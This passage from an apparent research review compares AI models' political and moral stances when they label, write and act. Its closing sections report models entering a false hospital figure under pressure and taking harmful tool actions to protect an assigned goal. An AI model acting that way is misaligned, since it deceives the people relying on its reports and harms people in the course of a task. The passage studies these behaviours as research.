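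The same four models also wrote neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports, which gives a rough measure of their slant in writing. GPT's summaries were slightly closer to left-wing coverage of the same events, and Gemini's were closer to right-wing coverage. When GPT mislabeled articles, it tended to place them too far right, while Gemini tended to place them too far left, except on elections. This fits the idea that readers judge slant relative to their own position. But there were only four models, the differences between their summaries were tiny, and a summary isn't a stated opinion.

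Excessive caution can also produce errors that look political. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three models label tweets about abortion. People had classed 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but Zephyr classed only 27.9% that way, and Mistral and Qwen 43.9%. All three models were labelling "against" tweets as "none". This looks like a pro-choice bias, but a model that avoids strong labels would also mostly undercount opposition here, because most of the tweets opposed abortion. Testing the models on mostly pro-choice tweets would show whether they undercount support just as badly.

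Models may also rely too much on tone. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared ideology labels from experts with those from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. An article's sentiment towards its topic generally had a larger estimated effect on the models' labels than on the experts'. A model that labels every harsh article about immigration as right-wing would mislabel left-wing criticism of immigration policy, whatever view of immigration the model itself expresses.

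### Four measures of the same models

A combination of measures might predict labels more reliably than quiz scores do. Rozado (2025) combined four measures in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He tested 20 conversational models, 6 base models and 2 models given extra training on left-wing or right-wing text.

His first measure compares the models' writing with speeches in the US Congress. He picked 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use unusually often, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans do, such as "balanced budget". He then checked which party's vocabulary each model's texts were closer to. The method also works fairly well on newspapers, where its results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of 48 outlets.

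For the second measure, GPT-4o-mini labelled the models' policy recommendations as left, centre or right. For the third, it labelled the sentiment of their comments about 290 public figures. The fourth is the average result of three political quizzes. All the conversational models leaned left in their vocabulary and policy recommendations. On average, they also favoured left-of-centre figures and scored left of centre on the quizzes.

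The measures give different results for base models, which scored near the centre on the quizzes but leaned slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, which would pull their scores towards the middle, so a near-centre quiz score may not mean that a base model is centrist. The measures also differ on how far right the model with right-wing training is. Its policy recommendations mostly matched that training, but it used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones.

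Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them to rank the conversational models. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased, followed by Grok, and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the most biased. But averaging hides disagreement between the measures. A model that is one standard deviation left of the group's average in its writing and one to the right on quizzes gets the same result as a model that is average on both. Rozado warns that a different mix of measures could produce a different ranking.

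The ranking is also a poor guide to choosing a labeller, because none of the four measures tests how the ranked models label other people's texts. GPT-4o-mini did all the labelling for the second and third measures, so any slant in its labels would affect the scores of every model in the ranking.

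## Experiments that change a model by training

Researchers can test whether a model's politics cause its labelling errors by giving copies of one model different political training and then comparing the copies. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of politics, because those models also differ in size, training data and ability.

### Left-wing and right-wing copies of one model

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) started with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that predicts missing words. They trained copies of it further on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right, after removing text that looked hateful. To measure each copy's politics, they showed it the statements in the Political Compass Test, had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree"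 and "oppose". This method is close to reading a fixed-choice answer from probabilities.

The model generally moved toward the political leaning of the text it was trained on. Training on left-wing Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, which runs from −10 (most liberal) to +10 (most conservative). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the social score changed by 1.60 points after training on Reddit posts and by 0.64 after training on news articles.

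Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model and the four partisan copies to detect hate speech and misinformation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task, and every copy got the same examples. On one of the two hate speech datasets, all five models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each label) between 88.3% and 88.8%. The gap was wider for misinformation, where the original scored 88.8%, the left-wing copies 88.6% and 87.8%, and the right-wing copies 86.5% and 86.0%.

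The overall hate speech scores conceal larger differences between the groups that the hate speech targeted:

| Target | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
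| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

In the full results, both left-wing copies were better than both right-wing copies at detecting hate speech against six of the ten groups, including Muslims and Asian people. White people were the only group for which both right-wing copies did better. For hate speech against men, the copy trained on right-wing news was the best of the four and the copy trained on right-wing Reddit was the worst, although Feng and colleagues describe the right-wing copies as better for this group too.

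On misinformation, the copies were more lenient towards their own side. Left-wing copies were stricter with false statements from right-wing outlets and missed more of those from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, and right-wing copies did the opposite. For example, a statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint and one by Donald Trump about record crime are both marked false in the dataset. Both left-wing copies accepted Sanders's statement and rejected Trump's, while both right-wing copies did the reverse.

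### What the experiment can show

The copies had the same starting point and the same labelled examples, so apart from random variation between training runs, any difference between them must come from the partisan text. This makes it possible to find effects of one or two points, which a comparison of commercial models would almost certainly miss because those models differ much more in ability. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, for instance, the F1 scores of eight models on hate speech against Black people ranged from 0.40 to 0.66. Commercial models also tend to have similar politics, as Sakhawat and colleagues found with the 26 models they tested, so there is little political variation to compare.

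Random variation is still a concern. The overall hate speech scores have margins of up to 0.7 points, and the scores for single groups, which are based on fewer texts, are given without margins.

The training also exposed the model to different wording as well as different opinions. A copy trained on right-wing Reddit may miss some hate speech simply because similar phrasing was common in its training data. Partisan text caused both the new quiz scores and the new labelling errors, but that doesn't show that the change in stance caused the errors.

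RoBERTa may also be a poor stand-in for the models people now use. It can't follow written instructions, so it had to learn each task from thousands of labelled examples, and this may have erased some of the differences between the copies. A prompted model gets only a description of the task, so its political leaning could affect its answers more. But a modern model has been trained on so much text from every side that further training on a single partisan collection might barely change it.

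*Navigating the digital spectrum* found that assigning models political roles only modestly affected their hate speech labels. It also tested the roles on a second task, labelling the sentiment towards 30 topics as positive or negative. Left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian roles each reduced accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist role reduced it by only about 3. Because roles on opposite sides reduced accuracy by similar amounts, some of the reduction probably came from playing a strong political role at all. A role in a prompt is temporary, so these results can't show how lasting political training would affect a modern model's labels.

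### How far a trained stance spreads

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers to questions on a single topic, such as race or immigration. GPT-4 had written a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each question. The researchers removed training questions that touched on the other test topics. The fine-tuned models then wrote answers on all six topics, and GPT-4 labeled each answer left, right or neutral.

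The new stance spread well beyond the training topic. After training on right-wing answers about race, GPT-3.5 also gave strongly right-wing answers about science. Llama-2-7B's answers shifted clearly on some topics after training on just 100 examples, and also after training on a set in which only about 2% of the examples were partisan.

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and labelled the results, so it might have been recognising its own partisan style. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the Political Compass and with Claude 3 Sonnet as the labeller, and found similar shifts. But their Political Compass scores also came from written answers, so this experiment shows transfer between topics but not between formats.

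*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a cause inside four models by comparing the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units in a model's network, before and after political fine-tuning. It then separated "general" political neurons from those tied to a single topic. If the general neurons influence both essays and multiple-choice answers, changing them should shift the political stance of both. *Navigating the digital spectrum* describes mixed results from attempts to steer models politically, both by fine-tuning them and by altering their internal activity as they run.

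### From writing to choosing

Two studies from 2026 trained models on free text and found changes in their fixed-choice answers.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. The answers were in dry academic prose and named no parties or politicians, but one set favoured free markets and another favoured left-wing economics. The models' written answers then shifted in the matching direction on most other subjects, including criminal justice and holiday planning. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt moved the original model the same way, but less. The shift also appeared in tests that need no judge model, including forced-choice questions.

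Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, rewarded Qwen3-14B for writing about left-wing and right-wing topics with equal balance and helpfulness. They call this consistency, but it is different from agreement between writing and choosing. They also had the model choose between pairs of US policy proposals and used its choices to place it on a scale with Kamala Harris at −9.6 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, although the method did not target its policy preferences. (The politicians' positions came from another model's simulation of their choices, so the scale itself is approximate.)

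Training on short answers had a less clear effect on writing. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 one-line answers each. One copy was trained to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, but their ratings on nine political questions changed in similar ways, with no clear direction.

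Terry then had the models explain some of their ratings. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 almost every time, while the retrained copies occasionally gave a 1. When he supplied a 1 as the Southern copy's answer and asked for a reason, the copy defended the low rating in one explanation, wrote in another that the answer should have been 9, and in a third called marriage equality "a basic human right".

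Some contradiction is expected here, because 1 was a rare answer and the model may have returned to its usual view when it wrote more. But the retrained copies also contradicted themselves when they explained ordinary ratings, which the original model almost always justified. The training therefore seems to have weakened the link between ratings and explanations. But many explanations were incoherent, so the training may also have damaged the model in general.

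The results of Terry and of Graham and colleagues also suggest that training on opinionated answers may teach a model to express strong opinions in general, as well as the particular ones in those answers. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, the free-market version of GPT-4.1 scored 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views and 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left ones. The original model scored 0.09 and 0.11.

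Training can change a model's scores on political questionnaires even when it isn't meant to change the model's opinions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on tasks such as classification and summarisation changed their scores significantly. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the prompt.

There is much less evidence on whether a trained stance carries over to labelling. Chen and colleagues, Terry, and Phan and colleagues all measured how models treat political questions, not how they label other people's texts. Researchers could update the RoBERTa experiment by having the left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-4.1 label the same news articles.

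### Training a model to agree with itself

Researchers have also trained models specifically to make their outputs match. Li and colleagues call their method consistency fine-tuning, and it has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions and then checks its own answers.
2. The researchers discard every pair in which the answer and the check disagree.
3. They fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs.
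4. They repeat the process with the new model's answers.

This training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. Over three rounds, the average consistency of Alpaca-30B rose from 65% to 94%. The starting figure was higher than the 60% in the first test, mainly because the model now reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, didn't help.

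Rodriguez and colleagues developed RankAlign to match a model's judgments across many candidate answers. It takes two candidates, one of which the model is more likely to write, and trains the model to be more confident in saying "Yes" to that one when asked if it is correct. For each pair, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log p(Yes | likelier answer) − log p(Yes | less likely answer)]),

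where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method reacts to the difference. The loss is small when the two "Yes" probabilities are in the right order and far apart.

RankAlign raised the correlation between writing and checking by an average of 0.32. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 on questions about categories and from 0.58 to 0.77 on synonyms. An adapted version of consistency fine-tuning slightly lowered both correlations.

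Neither method was tested on a model's own view of a normative question. Li and colleagues' closest tasks were harmful questions, where consistency rose from 52% to 83%, and recognising which persona had written a text, where it rose from 49% to 98%. The RankAlign experiments covered word meanings, next-word prediction and trivia.

### Consistent on which answer?

Consistency fine-tuning can improve accuracy because an answer that passes the model's own check is more likely to be correct. But even on factual tasks, accuracy can fall as consistency rises. In the task where the model changes one number in an equation, consistency rose from 82% after the first round to 97% after the third, while the accuracy of its written answers fell from 63% to 48%. Similarly, on trivia, RankAlign raised the correlation for Gemma-2-2B from 0.19 to 0.57 but lowered the share of correct answers that the model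 accepted from 64% to 40%.

A question such as euthanasia has no agreed answer that would reveal such a decline. Suppose a model supports legalising euthanasia in 60% of its paragraphs and, independently, in 60% of its fixed-choice answers. The two outputs agree 52% of the time, with both in favour in 36% of cases and both against in 16%. If researchers keep only the matching pairs, 69% of the training examples (36 out of 52) support legalisation, up from 60%.

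If the model reproduces that proportion exactly in both formats, a second round raises it to 84% and a third to 96%. By then a mild leaning has become a near-certainty, although the outputs' agreement rate of about 93% looks like success. A model that started at 40% would end up at 4% the same way. Real training won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the filter doesn't separate considered views from slight initial tilts.

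When the two formats lean in opposite directions, the filtered examples lean the same way as the more lopsided format. If 80% of the paragraphs support legalisation but only 30% of the choices do, then both support it in 24% of pairs and both oppose it in 14%, so 63% of the examples the filter keeps support it. The model becomes more consistent by moving towards the stance in its paragraphs, although there is no evidence that the paragraphs were a better guide to what it should value.

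A model could also become consistent by refusing to take sides. Phan and colleagues warn that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, while rewarding helpfulness alone makes it adopt whatever stance the prompt invites. So they multiply the balance score by a helpfulness score, and a useless answer scores zero however balanced it is. Researchers who train models to take the same stance across formats could do the same, and they should at least publish the model's stances before and after training as well as its consistency score.

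### Whether agreement is desirable

One argument for wanting a model to take the same stance when it writes as when it classifies is that otherwise it can't meaningfully have a value. If a model defends legal euthanasia in every essay and rejects it in every multiple-choice answer, it is arbitrary to call either position the model's value. Li and colleagues consider consistency critical for trust. Rodriguez and colleagues want models to report their "underlying beliefs" more consistently, and they point to a debate over whether language models can have beliefs at all and what rules of coherence those beliefs would have to follow. People who doubt that models have beliefs can still want agreement for a practical reason, since a company that tests a chatbot with a quiz needs the results to hold when the chatbot writes explanations for customers.

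The opposing argument is that some models should represent several outlooks. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate models for each of three political affiliations to label comments on LGBTQ+ news, and another model on the majority labels. The majority model's training data could not include the 11.3% of comments that had received three different labels, but the separate models could still learn from them. Making these models agree would defeat the purpose of training them separately.

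Feng and colleagues pooled the predictions of their partisan copies and reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9% on misinformation, compared with 88.6% for the best single copy. But pooling models often improves accuracy even when they have the same politics, so a fair test of whether combining different outlooks helps would also pool copies trained on the same kind of text.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a model can represent disagreement consistently. It could write that people reasonably disagree about euthanasia and choose "neutral" when classifying, or it could take one side in 60% of its answers and the other in 40% in both formats. Consistency fine-tuning can reduce this kind of pluralism by turning a 60–40 split into near-unanimity.

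RankAlign trains a model's judgments to follow what the model is likely to write. This makes sense for checking whether olives are fruit, but training a model to label political articles this way needs more caution, because it could build the model's own slant into its labels.

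## Moral judgments compared with choices and actions

Political studies usually compare a model's positions on an issue, while studies of moral questions more often compare the values a model states with what it chooses in a concrete situation. Economists make the same distinction for people between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. If someone says that privacy matters most to them but then passes on a friend's medical news, their stated and revealed preferences differ.

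Much of this research offers only indirect evidence on whether models take the same stance when writing and classifying, because the "action" is often also an option the model picks from a list. Two studies had models write longer text.

### The same dilemma, answered briefly and at length

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, made the closest comparison between choosing and writing. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should publicly disclose her health status. For each dilemma, the model picked "Action 1" or "Action 2" as the classification task and wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments as the generation task. They instructed it to begin with arguments for the action it agreed with and to put the most fitting values first.

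Nair and Wang scored 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, from the models' arguments and from their chosen actions, then correlated the two sets of scores. They did this instead of the simplest check, which is whether the first argument supports the chosen action. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the correlations were weak regardless of the number of arguments. Instruction tuning strengthened the correlations modestly, though they remained low for Mistral and OLMo.

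The models' long answers were also inconsistent with each other. Values inferred from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched values inferred from 5. Long answers were less consistent on survey topics such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas. So some of the gap between the models' choices and their writing may come from inconsistency in the writing.

Some of it probably also comes from the scoring. For the short answers, Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team games. Each value is a player, each action is a team, and the chosen action wins. A team's strength is the sum of its players' scores, so the action with more values attached is expected to win, and the scores barely change when it does.

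In the paper's worked example, every value starts with a score of 25. The model first chooses an action with five values over one with two, which raises each winning value's score by 0.013. It then chooses an action with three values over one with four, which raises each winning value's score by about 4.5. The second increase is more than 300 times as large as the first, almost entirely because of how many values the dataset lists for each action.

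For the long answers, a value's score depends on how early it first appears, averaged over the answers that mention it. Because answers that omit the value aren't counted, the number of arguments per answer can change a ranking even when the model's priorities stay the same. Suppose a model always puts honesty second, and puts privacy first in 10 dilemmas out of 100 and twelfth in the other 90. With 20 arguments, honesty appears 10% of the way through the list on average and privacy 54.5%, so honesty ranks higher. With 5 arguments, privacy appears only in the 10 answers where it comes first. Its average position is 20%, compared with 40% for honesty, so privacy ranks higher.

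The weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that models argue against their own choices. Counting how often the first argument supports the chosen action would test that directly, and the existing outputs should be enough.

### Stated values and written advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, also compared labels with free text, using 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. In the classification task, a model marked each of ten broad values, including security, achievement and tradition, as something the advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. The ten values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that several of these studies use. In the writing task, the model wrote the advice, and a judge model identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

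| Model | Agreement, advice written at once | Agreement, advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The scores are macro F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. All four models did only slightly better than random labels, and three of them did slightly worse when they reasoned in four steps before writing. Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice.

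However, this scoring treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the advice contradicts the model's earlier judgment. If a model marks seven values as worth encouraging and then writes a focused reply that draws on three of them, the other four count as mismatches, even though nothing in the reply goes against them.

Another of the paper's measures gives a rough idea of the gap's size by adding up how far each value moved (one step from "encourage" to "neutral", two from "encourage" to "discourage") and dividing by 20, the most that ten values could move. GPT-4o averaged 0.17 when it wrote at once, or about 3.4 steps per reply. Three or four omissions could produce that. The judge model's errors also contribute, since its agreement with human annotators was only moderate to good (kappa 0.62).

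### Professed values and chosen actions

Other studies replace the written advice with a second set of fixed options. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), the prompts placed the model in one of 12 countries and one of 11 areas of life, such as work or religion. The model rated how much it agreed with each of 56 values, then chose between descriptions of two actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it.

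The gap for a value is the distance

D = |v − a|,

where v is the rating and a is the choice, each averaged over eight prompts and put on the same scale. To compare whole countries or topics, the researchers average these distances, which are a form of Manhattan distance. For GPT-4o-mini, most gaps were small. The largest included those for "independent", "choosing own goals" and "moderate". They also depended on the country: "choosing own goals" had the largest gap of all 56 values in the Philippines but a small one in the United States. The model was answering as someone from each country, so this may reflect its picture of Filipinos and Americans more than any values of its own.

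Shen and colleagues reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree", and between 14% and 19% of each model's 7,392 pairs didn't match. The models' alignment rates look much worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18 and GPT-4o-mini 0.56, although they mismatched on 19% and 15% of pairs. The rates are F1 scores for the "disagree" answers, so they exclude the many pairs in which the model agreed both times. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance between "agree" and "disagree" answers lowers the scores.

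Faulty options may also account for a good part of the mismatches. People from nine of the countries checked 90 of the written actions and judged that 88% correctly expressed or rejected the intended value. Other options were accurate but extreme. In one example, the model agreed with being loyal but, as many loyal people would, chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support".

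#### From a principle to a case

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared a general principle with a choice in a scenario. Again, both outputs are fixed choices. They wrote 23 general questions, put each one in ten wordings, and paired it with several scenarios. If A is the principle that the model usually endorsed, the deviation is

D = |Pr(A in the scenarios) − Pr(A in general)|.

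The shift averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than a third of the scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

A large deviation doesn't always mean the model broke its own principle. GPT answered "yes" when asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the choice not to swerve into two people as a deviation from utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall results. But the general question was only about sacrificing one life, and about whether that is acceptable rather than what the car should do.

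Another general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. Answering "yes" is a claim about how people behave, not a stated preference. In the scenarios for that question, GPT chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the richer one when it played Kate, and it justified Kate's choice without mentioning her sex.

The paper also reports the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averaged 0.697 for GPT and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues take this to mean that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more than Gemini's. But the divergence is calculated from the same two probabilities as D, only weighted differently. D is 0.4 whether a principle's probability rises from 50% to 90% or falls from 99% to 59%, but the divergence is 0.37 in the first case and 1.22 in the second. GPT's higher figure could simply mean that it endorsed its principles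 more unanimously to begin with.

#### Ten models that choose alike

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to a questionnaire with choices in realistic situations, so both outputs are again fixed choices. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, rated how well 40 short statements about values described them. They then read 3,000 situations from Reddit posts and answered five questions about each. Every question offered four actions, each written to express a different one of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers gave 47 people the questionnaire and about 107 of the action questions.

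The models made nearly identical choices. For every pair of models, the correlation between how often they chose each value was 0.99 or 1.00. But questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with choices, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

With only ten values to correlate, neither figure is precise. A correlation of 0.32 across ten points is compatible with a true value from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the results can't show that models are less consistent than people.

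The near-perfect agreement between models may also have little to do with values. In one post, a parent is upset that their ex-partner plans to introduce their son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The parent could propose a meeting about their co-parenting agreement or insist on being consulted about all future plans. An adviser might pick the meeting because it is more likely to work, whatever they think about power or tradition.

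The human results fit this explanation. Individual participants differed widely, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but their average choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' choices. Some of these differences are noise. Each person answered far fewer questions than the models did, and people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

Huang and colleagues asked four of the models which action best expressed a given value, which is a labelling task. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average, so the gap isn't mainly a failure to recognise values. Accuracy fell somewhat when the models had to answer as a person who held that value, by up to 6.6 percentage points for Gemini on achievement.

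### How neutral options change the gap

A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects the measured gap between stated and revealed values. The researchers ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from the model's comparisons of pairs of values in the abstract (stated) and once from its choices between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas (revealed). Both rankings therefore come from choices between fixed options, and the researchers varied whether the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

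When models had to pick a side for both the stated values and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers only for the stated values raised it markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

Both effects can occur without any change in what the model prefers, because the rankings leave out neutral answers. Here is an invented model with four values, where 1 is the highest rank and tied values share the average of their ranks:

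| Value | Stated, forced | Stated, neutral allowed | Dilemmas, forced | Dilemmas, neutral allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Protection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the abstract, this model ranks creativity last and has no preference among the other three values. When forced to choose among those three, it picks whichever comes first in the question, which happens to put privacy on top. The resulting ranking correlates at only 0.2 with the forced choices in the dilemmas.

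When the model can answer "depends", it does so for every pair among those three values. It still picks a winner only in the comparisons that creativity loses, so the other values tie. With the arbitrary answers removed and only the real preference left, the correlation with the same dilemma choices rises to 0.77.

Now suppose the model can answer "depends" in the dilemmas too, and does so in all but three. In those three, it chooses protection over creativity, creativity over truthfulness in a case about a novel, and creativity over privacy in a case about a memoir. These few unusual cases determine the whole ranking, and its correlation with the stated ranking (neutral answers allowed) is −0.27.

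The real models gave neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, so a correlation of 0.7 may describe only a minority of a model's answers. The method also gives a model no credit for consistency when it answers "depends" both in the abstract and in the dilemmas, because the researchers discard those answers and rank the values by the rest.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its stated ranking by putting that ranking in the system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably help, and it lowered the correlation for the Claude models.

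### Acting against a judgment

A model could also judge that a specific action is wrong and then take it. The judgment-action gap is how often this happens. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured it with 248 main scenarios in which breaking a norm would bring some advantage.

In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The options are to enter the true figure, enter 29 minutes, or ask for an extension. For the judgment, the model reads about Dana in the third person, explains its reasoning and picks the right option. For the action, the prompt tells the model that it is Dana and requires a single-letter reply. Both outputs are again fixed choices, so "acting" here means picking an option in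 the role of the person involved.

The main tests used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. It judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana, it entered a false one, 29 minutes, in 20 of 32 runs. That counts as a gap because most of its actions went against its judgment.

#### Why the baseline matters

Reblitz-Richardson measured the gap under three conditions, using scenarios selected because the model was sometimes tempted:

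| Condition | Share of scenarios with a gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure removed | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Ordinary pressure | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.28 |
| Explicit order to break the norm | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.65 |

The model acts against its own judgment in about one in five scenarios that include a temptation (0.19). It still does so in one in ten when the bonus and the threatened jobs are removed and only mundane details remain, so temptation can't explain the full 0.19. The answers may differ because the model reasons before it judges but not before it acts, or because it judges someone else but acts as itself. Unstable judgments may also contribute, since rewording the judgment question changed the chosen option in about 30% of cases.

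The baseline therefore accounts for roughly half of the 0.19. The row for explicit orders shows that the test can detect a large gap, and that ordinary pressure has a much weaker effect than an order.

Reblitz-Richardson describes an earlier experiment, done in 2025 by George Strakhov with the model Claude as co-author. In it, 47.6% of paired choices changed between judging and acting. Strakhov and Claude collected one answer in each mode and had no baseline without pressure, so some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

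#### Why the excess is uncertain

On the 100 scenarios where both versions gave a usable result, pressure added 0.10 to the gap (95% interval 0.00 to 0.19). The data are therefore barely compatible with no effect.

The sample is small, and reducing 32 runs to a majority vote loses information. A scenario counts as a gap if the model takes the wrong action in 17 of the 32 runs, but not if it does so in 15. The selection also favours scenarios in which the model's runs are closely split, so the majority can easily flip. The software also reused random numbers across scenarios, so the runs weren't fully independent. Before Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this, the interval was 0.02 to 0.18.

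A more sensitive measure uses the probabilities of the answer letters. Let p be the probability of the norm-breaking option. The effect of pressure is

E = (p acting − p judging) under pressure − (p acting − p judging) without pressure.

On the selected scenarios, E was 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from 2.1 to 8.6. This is better evidence that pressure has some effect, though a modest one. The effect remained when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the scenarios on which the model's judgment was most stable, so unstable judgments don't fully explain it.

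#### The effect of post-training

Post-training is everything that turns a base model into a chatbot, including instruction tuning. Reblitz-Richardson compared five chatbots by calculating E over 586 scenarios, without selecting for temptation. The models gave only a letter for both the judgment and the action, with no written reasoning.

| Model | E, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
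| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained by Meta | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Tulu 3, post-trained by Ai2 from the same Llama base | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |

Meta's Llama and Tulu 3 started from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from post-training. Meta's and Ai2's post-training methods differ in many ways, so the specific cause is unknown. In OLMo-3, the gap was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from sample responses, and later stages changed it very little. An explicit instruction had a much larger effect than any of these, moving the same models by 50 to 62 points.

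Having the model reason about what was at stake before acting brought its actions closer to its judgments. Compared with restating the situation at similar length, reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking option by 35 percentage points for Llama and by 8 for OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually ran out of space. This seems to conflict with Rakshit and colleagues' finding that reasoning slightly weakened the link between values and advice. But a model choosing between three options can't leave anything out, and omissions may account for much of the gap between values and written advice.

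Greater agreement between judgment and action isn't always an improvement, either. Reblitz-Richardson also had Claude and GPT write scenarios in which following an approval rule would harm someone and openly breaking it would prevent the harm. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 54% of the scenarios without reasoning and in 25% after reasoning. Its separate judgments mostly matched the choices it made after reasoning, so it became more consistent but less protective.

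### From picking a letter to using a tool

An agent is a model that can act through software, for example by sending emails. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing what is right and doing it widens sharply in agents, because models that score well on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure. The tests of judgment and behaviour are different, so the situations differ as well as the kind of output.

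Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B the same underlying conflict in three formats: a choice between two letters, a story to answer in free text, and a task to carry out with tools. In each format, the model could keep its goal only by doing something harmful. This is one of the few experiments that include classification, generation and action.

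When the model chose a letter and then made a tool call, the letter predicted the action almost perfectly, but the model may simply have been carrying out the answer it had just given. When it did not pick a letter first, it took the harmful option more often with a tool call than in free text about the same story.

Adding a fictional story to the letter choice made the model refuse more often, but the conflicts most likely to end in harm stayed largely the same. A short quiz could therefore help find the riskiest situations for this model, even if it gave the wrong rate of harm for each one.

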